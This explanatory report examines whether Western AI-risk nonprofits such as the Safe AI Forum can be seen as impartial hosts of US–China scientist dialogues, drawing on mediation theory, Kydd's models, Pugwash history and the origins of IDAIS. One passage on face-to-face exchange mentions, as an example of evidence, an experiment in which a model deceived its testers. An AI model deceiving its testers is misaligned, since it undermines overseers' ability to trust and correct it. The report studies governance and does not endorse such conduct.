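# How impartial Western AI-risk organizations appear when they convene US–China scientist dialogues

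## Unofficial US–China dialogues on AI and what makes a convener impartial

The United States and China are the two leading developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but their governments seldom talk to each other about its dangers. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and took two years to agree to another, as the newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). Private organizations have filled part of the gap by inviting scientists, former officials and policy experts from both countries to closed meetings, some of which end with a statement that the participants sign and publish. Since 2023 the hosts have included Western organizations whose purpose is to warn of catastrophic AI risk and reduce it. Their best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS),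 run by the nonprofit Safe AI Forum (SAIF).

An AI-risk organization that hosts these dialogues has an opinion on the question it asks others to discuss. Suppose a group whose founders think AI could kill much of humanity invites a professor in Beijing and another in California to spend three days discussing that danger. The Chinese professor might hesitate because the group is Western and may share the US government's goals, or because it has already made up its mind and may want signatures more than discussion. A critic in Washington might suspect the same group of being so eager for agreement that it will concede too much to Beijing. Whether these people can accept the group as a fair host depends partly on what it does and partly on what "fair" means here.

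### What a Track II dialogue is, and what its convener decides

A Track II dialogue is an unofficial meeting of experts from rival states who speak for themselves, not their governments. A Track 1.5 dialogue also includes serving officials, who attend in a personal capacity. Track 1 is official diplomacy. According to *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), officials in a Track 1.5 meeting can try out ideas without being publicly held to them, and Track II talks are sometimes even more open because no officials attend. Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer, coined the term Track II in 1981. In *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), Peter Jones rather regrets that the practice came to be called "diplomacy", since the participants are not diplomats and cannot commit anyone.

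Participants in unofficial, or Track II, dialogues are often close to government officials. Before a US–China meeting on military AI in Thailand in May 2024, the American team met Pentagon officials and planned to meet them again afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. In earlier rounds, the group had role-played a case in which a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to kill the other's pilot, and found that neither side would believe it was an accident. One participant credited Track II talks with getting AI onto the agenda of the Biden–Xi summit of November 2023. The participant was assessing their own work, but the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also says in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* that Track II statements have informed official negotiations.

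The convener is the organization that invites the participants, sets the agenda and arranges the funding. Sometimes a second institution, often from the other country, shares formal responsibility as co-host. Most of a convener's decisions look administrative, and nearly all of them affect what a meeting can conclude. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, a manual for organizers of US–China meetings on extreme AI risk, go through them in detail:

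- **Guests.** They want people who will engage constructively, for instance because they are keen to improve AI safety. They suggest adding participants from third countries, so that the meeting looks less like a contest between two.
- **Agenda.** They favor technical questions, on which people can work towards an answer together, and would keep away from military applications.
- **Place.** Singapore and Switzerland appeal to them because both have fairly good relations with both powers.
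- **Money.** It should come from foundations with no strong tie to a political party and no reputation for a hawkish or dovish line on the countries taking part.
- **Closing text.** Publishing one can let experts and governments on each side know that the other side is worried too. When participants sign it, it becomes a consensus statement, and whoever writes the first draft has a good deal of influence over it.

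### Loss of control and misuse

The extreme risks on these agendas are mostly misuse and loss of control. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or making biological weapons. Loss of control is when people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

A convener has reason to keep misuse and loss of control separate because the two differ politically. Misuse by non-state actors is a threat both governments share. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the talks agreed in May 2026 as a way to keep powerful models away from such actors. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing, named the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors among the most pressing risks, Concordia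 AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that month. Concern about loss of control depends on a forecast of how more capable systems will behave, and Chinese institutions differ on it. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought loss of control unlikely in the near term, according to another issue of the newsletter. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and respected foreign-policy institute, warned in May 2026 that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological and financial trouble. By September the country's AI regulator was also flagging loss of control, according to the headline of a brief in the newsletter.

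Some Chinese experts share Western concerns about losing control of AI, but Chinese experts still disagree about how much priority the risk deserves. A convener who puts it at the top of the agenda is therefore taking a position in that debate.

### Impartial but not neutral

"Impartial" and "neutral" mean much the same in ordinary speech, but judging a convener requires separate definitions. An impartial convener treats the participants and their countries fairly, whatever its own view on the question under discussion. A neutral convener holds or expresses no view on that question.

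Jones advises people who run Track II meetings to be impartial but not neutral. Guest and colleagues paraphrase this to mean that they should treat participants fairly and should say what they think if they have a strong view. Guest and colleagues add that facilitators should be open about why they took on the role, because trust suffers if participants discover an unexpected motive later. By this standard, an organization that campaigns against extreme AI risk can still be an impartial convener if it is open about its cause and does not choose who gets to speak based on that cause.

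The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) makes the same distinction. Impartiality cannot mean having no values, because UN mediators have to uphold certain universal principles and may need to say so openly. Under the guidance, a mediator should also have no material interest in the outcome, refuse support that comes with conditions damaging to impartiality, and avoid association with punitive measures against a party.

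Two of these tests, punitive measures and material interest, are awkward for the organizations at issue here. Many in China consider American export controls on advanced chips part of containment, meaning policy designed to hold back the country's AI development. A convener whose staff or funders also argue for such controls has trouble meeting the first test, even if it treats its Chinese guests courteously. Material interest is harder to assess. A nonprofit that raises money to reduce AI risk benefits when eminent scientists sign a statement that the risk is grave, so it has an interest in what the meeting concludes. That interest is compatible with fairness between nations, because the nonprofit benefits equally whichever country the scientists come from.

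The borrowed standard applies to AI dialogues only up to a point. The UN guidance and Jones's handbook both deal mainly with violent conflict, and Guest and colleagues are unsure how much of the advice on facilitators applies to scientists discussing AI. The dispute itself defines the sides in a civil war, whereas a Chinese and an American researcher at an AI safety meeting may agree with each other about loss of control and disagree with many of their own compatriots.

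People mean different things by "impartial," even within the field. At an event described in Duke University's *Viewing Conflicts as Problems to Be Solved Can Help Diplomacy*, Jones said that for a human rights advocate, impartiality means applying human rights norms, most of which exist to protect the weak from the strong, while someone whose job is to resolve a conflict means something else by it. An AI safety organization resembles the advocate in some ways. It may apply one standard to laboratories in San Francisco and Hangzhou and sincerely call that impartial, while a guest who never agreed to the standard sees the host as arguing for its own position.

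### Favoring a country and favoring a conclusion

Two invented meetings show the difference between the suspicions.

A policy institute in Washington convenes the first dialogue. It has no opinion about whether AI could escape human control. It invites fifteen Americans and five Chinese. One session examines the safety failures of Chinese developers, but none examines those of American developers. The Chinese guests receive the draft closing text in English on the last evening. The institute is neutral on AI risk but partial toward the United States.

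At the second meeting, a foundation invites ten scientists from each country, alternates between Beijing and Geneva, pays for good interpreters and gives both delegations equal time. All twenty scientists have already signed a public warning about human extinction. The foundation considered several well-known Chinese and American skeptics but invited none of them. The closing text calls loss of control an urgent danger. Neither delegation has reason to complain that its country was treated unfairly, but the foundation determined the conclusion by choosing whom to invite.

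Advice to organizers tends to guard against favoring one country, the Washington institute's fault, but to tolerate presuming that AI is dangerous, the foundation's fault. Guest and colleagues ask for a non-partisan dialogue, by which they mean one that favors neither country and no political party. The requirement doesn't cover views on how dangerous AI is. They count it as a harmful outcome if participants dwell too much on the benefits of powerful AI and too little on its risks, and they want facilitators to bring the talk back to safety. They do warn organizers against assuming that any particular policy under discussion is desirable, and they want participants to be able to shape the result. Their stated aim is to make dialogues better at reducing large-scale risk, so some of this emphasis comes with the topic, just as a conference on earthquake safety need not invite people who deny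 earthquakes. But that comparison works only to the extent that the danger from AI is as well established as earthquakes are, which a skeptical guest would dispute.

The two kinds of partiality can also overlap, when a conclusion hurts one country more than the other or when only one government wants to discuss the topic. Something like this happened at the official talks in Geneva in 2024. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese side brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. A private convener who limited the agenda to extreme risks that year would have matched the American agenda, even if nationality had nothing to do with the choice. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai raised a related worry in May 2026,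 in remarks that AI Safety in China translated. Cai supports cooperation on high-risk issues, including loss of control in autonomous systems, but said that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States alone defines. Cai is objecting to who writes the framework, not doubting the risk, and listeners who confuse the two may also mistake someone's real doubt about the risk for national resentment.

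### Who convenes

The most useful count of these dialogues is in *The State of AI Safety in China* (May 2024) by Concordia AI, which staff member Kwan Yee Ng describes in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. Concordia found eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Two of them, including IDAIS, dealt mainly with the safety and governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Concordia compares the eight with more than forty US–China dialogues on all subjects, but the eight also include dialogues between China and other Western countries. Participants were mostly foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer scientists and people from industry. Concordia chose the categories itself and wants more dialogue on frontier safety, which could affect where it sees gaps.

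The available count of these dialogues is now old. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues wrote in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (January 2025) that Track II dialogues had become more numerous. Meetings of this kind have continued over the past two years, though they don't establish that the number has grown. Most of the conveners are established foreign-policy institutions, usually with a Chinese partner. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University run a long-standing dialogue on AI and national security, which Brookings says in *From Geneva* (2026) has rested on mutual interest, not mutual trust. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy brings younger scholars together with the Tsinghua center where Xiao Qian works, and published their paired essays, some on AI, in *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026). At the Carnegie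 Endowment for International Peace, Scott Singer convenes Track II meetings of AI experts.

Other dialogues cover AI as one subject among several. In October 2025, the China-U.S. Green Fund and its American partner, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, held the eighth round of their digital economy talks in Beijing and issued a joint text, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). A Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing in August 2026 brought together Chinese government agencies and American participants, including the New York-based Asia Society. Its agenda included AI, trade and political trust, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

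These institutions also have a cause, since they believe that Washington and Beijing should keep talking. A hawk in either capital would not call that neutral. IDAIS differs in that its organizers' cause is a claim about the technology.

### What can count as evidence of how a convener appears

Wolters Kluwer's blog post *Reflections On Neutrality* distinguishes actual neutrality, whether mediators can deliver a fair process, from accepted neutrality, whether the parties believe they can. (The post uses "neutral" roughly to mean "impartial".) A mediator may have one without the other. Melissa Katsoris's *Does Nationality Influence Neutrality* discusses how nationality alone can affect the way the parties see a mediator. A Western host cannot change that by behaving well.

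A confidential survey or set of interviews would be the most direct way to learn whether people accept a convener as impartial. A good one would question Chinese and American participants separately, distinguish favoritism toward a country from favoritism toward a conclusion, and include people who declined the invitation. Most public statements by participants, organizers and officials are less direct evidence and need careful reading.

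Attendance is weak evidence that a scientist considers the convener impartial. A scientist may accept an invitation to hear what the other side is working on, or to meet famous colleagues. One American in the Thailand series told DefenseScoop that they were sure every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the American side, but that they didn't mind because the Americans wanted to get information across. Staying away is just as ambiguous. Guest and colleagues note that people may avoid a dialogue they consider biased because they disagree with the bias, fear for their reputation, or are forbidden to go by their employer. A second or third visit is stronger evidence than the first, because by then the scientist has seen how the convener behaves.

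Co-hosting a meeting is a bigger commitment for an institution than sending a professor. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer government connections than American ones on average, because the Chinese state has more influence over universities and companies. If that is right, a Chinese university that co-hosts a meeting probably does so without government objection, which is fair evidence that the convener isn't working for the American side. It is much weaker evidence that the convener hasn't rigged the discussion. Signatures on a joint warning look more promising on that question, but a scientist who already feared losing control of AI might sign one no matter who organized the meeting. A signature from someone with a record of doubting that risk would be much stronger evidence.

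Public remarks are an imperfect guide to what participants think, because guests tend to thank their hosts, many dialogues forbid participants to reveal who said what, and Chinese participants may face limits on what they can say. Criticism therefore deserves more weight than praise. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) contains a mild example. Sun Chenghao is a fellow of the Tsinghua center, and Xu Yanzi works at an American think tank. They want more scientists in Track II talks on AI, partly because academics tend to stick to technical matters and their own contribution instead of discussing existential risks with "an alarmist attitude". They name no convener, so the remark cannot be read as a judgment of IDAIS. It does show that a Chinese specialist in US–China relations saw a drawback in talk of extinction, but the complaint is about tone and subject and does not mention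 Western bias.

Official reactions are hard to interpret for a different reason. Governments have long disliked unofficial diplomacy of every sort. In 1799, after a private citizen went to Paris to discuss relations with France, the US Congress passed the Logan Act, which makes such unauthorized diplomacy punishable by fines or prison. Jones reports that many American diplomats in the 1980s and 1990s still regarded Track II as irrelevant or a nuisance. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's Secretary of State, recalls in the foreword to Jones's book that he was "somewhat leery of it". More than once he had the State Department tell a foreign government that Washington did not endorse some private initiative, though he did not doubt most of the organizers' motives. An official who is cold toward an AI safety dialogue may dislike unofficial diplomacy in general, so one would have to know whether the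 same official is any warmer toward Brookings before blaming the convener's cause.

Attacks on a convener in the press or in politics show what outsiders think, or what they find it useful to say. Outsiders were not in the room, so they cannot say firsthand how the convener treated its guests. But their attacks do make attending riskier, both for an American who might be called naive about Beijing and for a Chinese scientist with a cautious employer. A convener can therefore lose participants who consider it fair.

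## When an interested convener is believed: mediation theory and the Pugwash Conferences

Conveners carry messages as well as hosting meetings. An organizer back from Beijing may tell people in Washington that Chinese scientists take the danger of advanced AI seriously, and may later tell people in Beijing the same about American scientists. Most listeners weren't in the room, so they must decide how much to trust the organizer. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in international mediation, where a third party tells each side what the other is likely to do.

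### Why a mediator who only wants peace is not believed

Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, argued that a mediator with no stake in a dispute is useless for the common task of persuading one side to make a concession by warning that the other will otherwise fight. This challenges the view of many diplomats and scholars that a mediator should have no stake.

Kydd starts from two cases. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell General Galtieri that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri didn't believe it. Haig's sympathies were with the British, so Haig would have wanted Argentina to believe it in any case. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, where the Russians warned Slobodan Milosevic to take a NATO ground attack seriously, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Russia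 sympathized with Serbia and would hardly have urged it to give way for nothing. (Kydd notes that another scholar disputes this account of Milosevic's decision.)

Kydd's model shows that being unbiased would not have helped Haig. The article gives an example in which two countries are dividing something worth 100 points, and Country 1 holds 60 of them. In a war, Country 1 would have a 40 percent chance of taking everything and would lose 30 points to the fighting itself. Country 2 would lose between 0 and 40 points to the fighting, and only Country 2 knows the figure. If Country 1 concedes nothing, there is a 50 percent chance that Country 2 will fight.

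A mediator now gets a hint, right 60 percent of the time, about whether Country 2 would fight over the existing division. Whatever the mediator says, if Country 1 believes it, will change the offer:

- If Country 1 hears that Country 2 would fight, its best choice is to keep about 42 points and give up the rest.
- If it hears that Country 2 would not fight, its best choice is to keep 50.

Suppose the hint is that Country 2 would not fight. If the mediator reports this truthfully, Country 1 makes the smaller concession, and the chance of war is 20 percent because the hint may be wrong. If the mediator lies and says that Country 2 is ready to fight, Country 1 concedes more, and the chance of war falls to about 3 percent. A mediator who cares only about preventing war will therefore give this warning whatever the hint was. Country 1 can work this out, so it learns nothing from the warning, even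 when it is true.

A mediator who also wants Country 1 to keep its share has a reason to say when a concession is unnecessary, which makes its advice to concede believable. With these numbers, and if war harms the mediator as much as it harms Country 1, the mediator will be honest only if it cares about Country 1's share at least 0.78 times and at most about 1.38 times as much as Country 1 does. Above the upper limit, the mediator would hide a real threat to protect Country 1's share.

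Kydd calls a mediator "unbiased" if it is eager for the parties to agree but doesn't care how they divide the points. Such a mediator is impartial between the countries but not neutral about whether they reach an agreement.

### What a convener's report is worth

An AI-risk organization that favors neither China nor the United States is in much the same position. It wants both countries to be careful, and each is more likely to be careful if it believes the other is. So the organization has a reason to tell each country that the other takes the risk seriously, whether or not this is true. A listener can doubt the report without suspecting the organization of favoring either country.

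Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the report's value:

P(serious | report) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Here p is the listener's estimate, before hearing the report, of the probability that the other side takes the risk seriously, and q is the probability that the convener would make the report if it were false. The formula assumes that the convener always makes the report when it is true.

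If the listener begins undecided about whether the other side is serious (p = 0.5), then in 100 such cases the other side is serious in 50, and the convener says so each time. A convener who also calls the other side serious in the 50 cases when it is not (q = 1) makes 100 reports, of which 50 are true, so the listener stays at 0.5. A convener who makes the false report in only one in five of those cases (q = 0.2) makes 60 reports, of which 50 are true, so a report raises the listener's belief to about 0.83.

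| Chance of the same report if it is false (q) | Listener who began at 0.5 | Listener who began at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Persuading a skeptic takes a far more reliable convener than persuading an undecided listener. Raising a skeptic's belief from 0.2 to 0.83 requires a convener that would make a false report only one time in twenty.

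Repeating a report doesn't make it more credible if the convener would say the same thing every time. A second convener can add credibility if it judges independently. If two independent conveners would each always make a report when it is true and half the time when it is false, both would make a false report only a quarter of the time. A listener who hears both should then raise the probability that the report is true from 0.5 to 0.8. The second report adds much less if the conveners share staff, funders and guests.

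To be believed, a convener must sometimes report bad news. An organizer who came home and said that the guests had dismissed the danger would be easier to believe after the next meeting. But the guests might not come back after such a report, and confidentiality rules may forbid it. Also, if people expect an honest convener to report any good news, they will take silence as a bad sign.

The other way to be believed is to share the listener's interests, as Chernomyrdin did. A Washington official who fears that America will slow down for nothing might dismiss an AI-risk campaigner's account of Chinese concern but listen to a well-known China hawk who came back from Beijing and said the same thing. In Beijing, a Chinese scientist who wants the country's AI industry to succeed would be more credible about American concern than any Western nonprofit. Having a co-host is therefore useful for credibility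 as well as courtesy.

### Vouching for people who might cheat

Kydd's 2003 model is about threats, but a convener who says "they take it seriously" is vouching for someone. Kydd (2005) covers vouching in *The Honest Broker*, a working paper on mistrust, and reaches a different conclusion about bias.

Two parties each decide whether to cooperate. Both gain if both cooperate, but each fears that the other will take advantage. Parties differ in whether they prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner. A mediator has some information about each party's preference and privately tells each one whether the other can be trusted. In a single encounter, a mediator who favors one party will vouch for it whether or not it can be trusted, because the mediator doesn't mind if it exploits the other. A mediator who only wants cooperation will vouch for everyone, because that makes cooperation more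 likely. The parties can believe only a mediator who is "exploitation averse", meaning one who would rather see no cooperation than see either side exploited.

Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a convener scores mutual restraint in AI development at 10, restraint by only one country at −10, and restraint by neither at 0. The convener thinks one country is 90 percent likely to keep its word and the other 30 percent. If the convener vouches for both, the chance of mutual restraint is 27 percent and the chance of one-sided restraint is 66 percent. The expected score is 2.7 − 6.6 = −3.9, so the convener does better to warn them. A convener that scores one-sided restraint at 0 expects 2.7 and vouches for both anyway.

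What kind of convener an AI-risk organization is depends on why it is worried. If it thinks a one-sided slowdown would give the lead to the less careful developer, it is exploitation averse, and both countries have grounds to trust it. If it thinks every laboratory that slows down makes the world safer, it may welcome one-sided restraint, and then neither country should rely on its assurances. Kydd thought mediators with such preferences would be rare, but they may be less rare among people who fear the technology itself more than either country's lead in it.

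The strength of a mediator's interest in peace also matters. In the conflict version of the model, a mediator that is too averse to war will say anything to prevent it. An organization that believes human extinction is at stake has a similarly strong motive, so a Chinese or American official may discount its word, however honest its staff are.

Reputation can partly make up for this. In a repeated version, the parties stop using a mediator who has vouched for someone who then cheats. A mildly biased mediator who wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to be honest, though strong bias still outweighs that reason. Kydd contrasts Bill Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who stood to gain a great deal and was unlikely to get another such chance, with the Scandinavian countries, which mediate often. An annual series of AI meetings gives its convener a similar reason to be careful. But the threat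 of dismissal works only if people discover the false assurance, and it could take years to learn that a laboratory had never meant to hold back a dangerous model.

### Studies of biased and unbiased mediators

Statistical studies of real mediations disagree about bias, in part because they define it differently and look at different conflicts.

Isak Svensson of Uppsala University has produced the most evidence in favor of biased mediators. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson 2013) summarizes several studies of civil wars and reports that, between 1989 and 2003, mediators who leaned toward the government were particularly effective at bringing about settlements. Governments fear that rebels will misuse the recognition and power a deal gives them, and rebels can ease this fear by accepting a mediator close to the government. *Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson 2009) examined 124 peace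 agreements from 1989 to 2004 and found that biased mediation more often led to power sharing, outside security guarantees and provisions for justice. Svensson argues that this is because neutral mediators mainly want the war to end and so hurry the parties toward a deal, while biased mediators make sure the agreement protects their own side's interests.

A convener eager for a joint statement could make the same mistake as a hurried mediator and settle for a vague text, which is easier to agree on before the meeting ends than a precise one.

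Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, reached the opposite conclusion about bias, finding that impartial mediators generally did better. Rauchhaus combined a model like Kydd's with data on international disputes, in which coders had rated each third party's bias on a five-point scale. But in this model an impartial mediator prefers an outcome between the two settlements on offer, so it does care about the terms. Kydd points out that the two results need not conflict, because the "unbiased" mediator in Kydd's model doesn't care about the terms.

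In *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, Beber (2012) also argues, from qualitative evidence, that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. But all these comparisons share a problem, because mediators are not assigned to wars at random. Beber argues that the third parties most likely to settle a dispute are unlikely to come forward. If so, the record of those who did is weaker evidence of what kind of mediator would work best.

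Research on teams of mediators applies more directly to a dialogue with hosts from two countries. Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, studied mediation in civil wars between 1989 and 2005, almost half of which involved more than one mediator. Teams that included a friend of each side were more likely to get an agreement signed, but only when the team was small. Each side had someone to look after its interests and someone whose information about the other side it could believe. A Chinese and a Western institution that host a meeting together might have the same advantage if each is close to its own country's participants. If both hosts belong to the AI safety community, however, they balance each other by nationality but not by opinion.

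A mediator's knowledge may matter as much as its bias. Burcu Savun built a measure of mediators' independent information from their diplomatic posts, trade and alliances with the parties. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, report that the predicted chance of success is 1.4 percent for mediators with no such information, 6 percent with a little, 18 percent with a medium amount and 40 percent with a lot. Embassies and alliances also create sympathies, so the best-informed mediator is often biased. Kydd makes this point about Haig, who understood British officials because of his long association with them, which was also why Argentina didn't listen to him.

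These figures come from wars and armed crises. They don't give the odds of success for an AI dialogue, which has no ceasefire to sign, but they are evidence against the rule that a third party must be free of preferences to be useful.

A mediator can also make up for its known sympathies by acting evenhandedly. Carnevale and Choi, in *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*, distinguish the bias people expect because of a mediator's ties from bias in the mediator's conduct. Their example is the Soviet premier Aleksei Kosygin, who mediated between India and Pakistan at Tashkent in 1966. Although the Soviet Union had closer ties to India, Kosygin worked for balanced press coverage and even alternated which country's name came first. But Svensson reports that when Norway mediated in Sri Lanka, it helped the Tamil Tigers build up the organization they needed for peace talks, and people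 came to see it as favoring the rebels. When the parties are unequal, treating them identically helps the stronger one, and helping the weaker one looks like taking sides. A convener who pays travel costs or provides interpreters for one delegation faces a small version of this problem.

### What changes when scientists meet face to face

In Kydd's models, the parties depend on the mediator for information about each other. Scientists at a dialogue can question each other directly, and the convener's honesty hardly matters to that exchange. A Chinese researcher who wonders whether an American colleague really worries about losing control of AI can ask, and can judge from the follow-up answers whether the worry is informed. If the American presents an experiment in which a model deceived its testers, the Chinese researcher may be able to repeat it at home.

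Fey and Ramsay's main result makes it matter even less. They prove that in a crisis negotiation, a mediator that knows only what the parties choose to tell it can achieve nothing they couldn't achieve by talking directly. A party with a reason to mislead its opponent has the same reason to mislead a mediator whom the opponent will believe. When they reanalyzed data on 688 crises between 1937 and 1984, mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether disputes ended. A mediator can help if it brings facts of its own, as Robert Gates did in 1990 by showing Indian and Pakistani leaders what American intelligence and war games implied about a war between them.

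For AI, the counterpart of Gates's war games is technical evidence about what models do. Such evidence can be convincing no matter who presents it, but it can't settle whether a company would delay a profitable product or whether a government would enforce a limit. Those are private intentions, and scientists from either country may not know what their own side intends.

Talk among scientists may also achieve more than these models predict. Fey and Ramsay's proof concerns opponents in a crisis, each of whom gains if the other gives way. Kydd notes that talk alone works well when people's interests coincide. Two friends arranging where to meet, for example, have no reason to lie. Two researchers who both fear losing control of AI have partly the same interests.

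The formula also applies to the convener's choice of guests. If the convener invites only Chinese scientists who have already voiced worry about loss of control, an American guest will meet worried scientists whatever the rest of the field thinks, so q is close to 1. The American can trust each of them completely and still learn very little about Chinese scientists in general.

Officials and journalists are less able than the guests to judge the dialogue, because they have only a joint statement and what the participants choose to tell them. The convener's motives therefore matter to them nearly as much as Haig's did to Galtieri.

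### The Pugwash Conferences

During the Cold War, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs brought scientists from rival powers together to discuss a danger on which the founders had already taken a position. On July 9, 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a manifesto in London that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. They warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. They also wrote that "most of us are not neutral in feeling" about the struggle between communism and its opponents. The signers agreed about the bomb even though their politics differed. Russell had been a fierce critic of the Soviet Union, while the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie was a French communist.

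Twenty-two scientists came to the first conference in July 1957, in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Seven were American and three Soviet, and the physicist Zhou Peiyuan came from China. Cyrus Eaton, a Cleveland industrialist born in the village, paid for the meeting and lent the house where it was held.

Eaton's money made the conference possible but then became a liability in the United States. He was openly friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, publicly attacked American Cold War policy and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. Critics could point to the conference's funder without engaging with its papers. The American organizers looked for foundation money instead, and for a time they preferred to call the meetings Conferences on Science and World Affairs, leaving out Pugwash, the name of Eaton's village.

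Around 1960 the staff of the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated communist influence in the United States, wrote an analysis of the Pugwash Conferences. It treated them largely as a means of spreading Soviet propaganda, which well-meaning Western scientists had failed to recognize.

The senators' staff had reason to ask about the Soviet delegates. The Soviet Academy of Sciences chose them, the Communist Party had to approve their travel, and they seldom contradicted their government's position in open session. Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the Soviet group in the early years, was one of the Academy's most senior officials. Americans would often have failed to learn what Soviet physicists privately thought. But because of these ties, the delegates could pass what they heard to people in power in Moscow, which dissidents could not have done.

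Not all communist governments saw the conferences as friendly either. Chinese scientists stopped attending in the early 1960s, when Beijing was breaking with Moscow and denouncing the superpowers' test ban treaty as a fraud, and they stayed away until the mid-1980s. Beijing probably saw the conferences, which a Senate subcommittee had considered too pro-communist, as a place where the Soviet Union made deals with the Americans.

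American officials began to take the conferences more seriously around the time of the Senate analysis. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow attended the Moscow conference in late 1960, just before both took senior posts under President Kennedy, Wiesner as science adviser. At the London conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists discussed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests without foreign inspectors on site. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The two governments could not agree on inspections, and the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, but the proposal had moved from a private meeting to correspondence between heads of government within months.

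At a 1964 Pugwash conference in India, American participants argued that missile defenses would speed up the arms race. Soviet participants found this odd at first because defensive weapons seemed harmless to them. The two governments signed a treaty limiting such defenses in 1972, but many other people had made the same argument in the meantime, so it is hard to say how much Pugwash contributed to the change in Moscow. A clearer case of officials using Pugwash as a channel came in 1967, when two Frenchmen with connections to the conferences carried messages between Washington and Hanoi, with Henry Kissinger as the intermediary. The attempt to open peace talks failed, but the US government had chosen to make it through people it knew from the conferences.

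Between the first meeting and these later ones, Eaton had stopped funding the meetings, participants with government experience had joined the academics, and the discussions had turned to specific problems, such as how to detect a nuclear test, on which a scientist could be shown to be wrong. By then Kennedy wanted a test ban, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had badly frightened both governments. Because all this happened within a few years, the history can't show how much difference the change of funders made by itself.

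Soviet delegates remained tied to their state throughout, but American officials dealt with them anyway. The organizers also kept to their cause. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project and later ran the conferences for many years, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash and used his Nobel lecture to call for abolishing nuclear weapons.

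## Who organizes the International Dialogues on AI Safety and who pays for them

Four scientists officially convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in October 2023. Two worked in the West, Yoshua Bengio at the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley. The other two, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, worked at Tsinghua University. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, "organized and facilitated" the meeting, according to its announcement, *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). FAR.AI's partners were the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which is Russell's research group, and the Ditchley Foundation, whose country house near Oxford was the venue.

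FAR.AI and CHAI both work on AI safety. The press release for the meeting, Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), includes the Ditchley Foundation's description of itself as working towards "the renewal of democratic societies, states and alliances". A Chinese guest looking for a Western political purpose would have found it more easily there than in anything the AI safety groups wrote about themselves. The site of the International Dialogues on AI Safety names other partners for later dialogues: the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, for Venice in September 2024, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for Shanghai in July 2025.

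### How the Safe AI Forum left FAR.AI

FAR.AI developed the first dialogue with Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, who later founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF). Its mission is to "drive global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks" and to ensure that everyone shares in the benefits of AI. SAIF began in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI, meaning FAR.AI, already a registered charity, received and administered its money.

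FAR.AI has given two dates for SAIF's independence. Its page about SAIF, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, puts the separation in the second half of 2024. Its May 1, 2025 announcement, *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI*, reports that the two teams had finished the transfer, which they began once SAIF had its own charitable status.

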